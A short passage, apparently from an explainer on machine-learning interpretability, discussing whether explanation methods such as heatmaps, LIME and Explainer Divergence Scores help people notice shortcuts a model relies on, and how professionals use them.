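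Studies also disagree about whether explanations can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure whether an explanation method can do this, and argues that some methods may be effective. If so, explanations contain useful information that people might still miss, as most participants in the bus experiment did with the specially designed maps.

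Developers can also do more with an explanation than most participants could. In interviews covered by Müller, professionals described using heatmaps to form ideas about what a model relies on and then testing those ideas. Among the experiments in the table, only the hotel-review experiment let people change an input and see how the model responded, and LIME didn't help them. But the research with professionals also found that some stopped looking for other problems after finding one apparent problem in a few examples.
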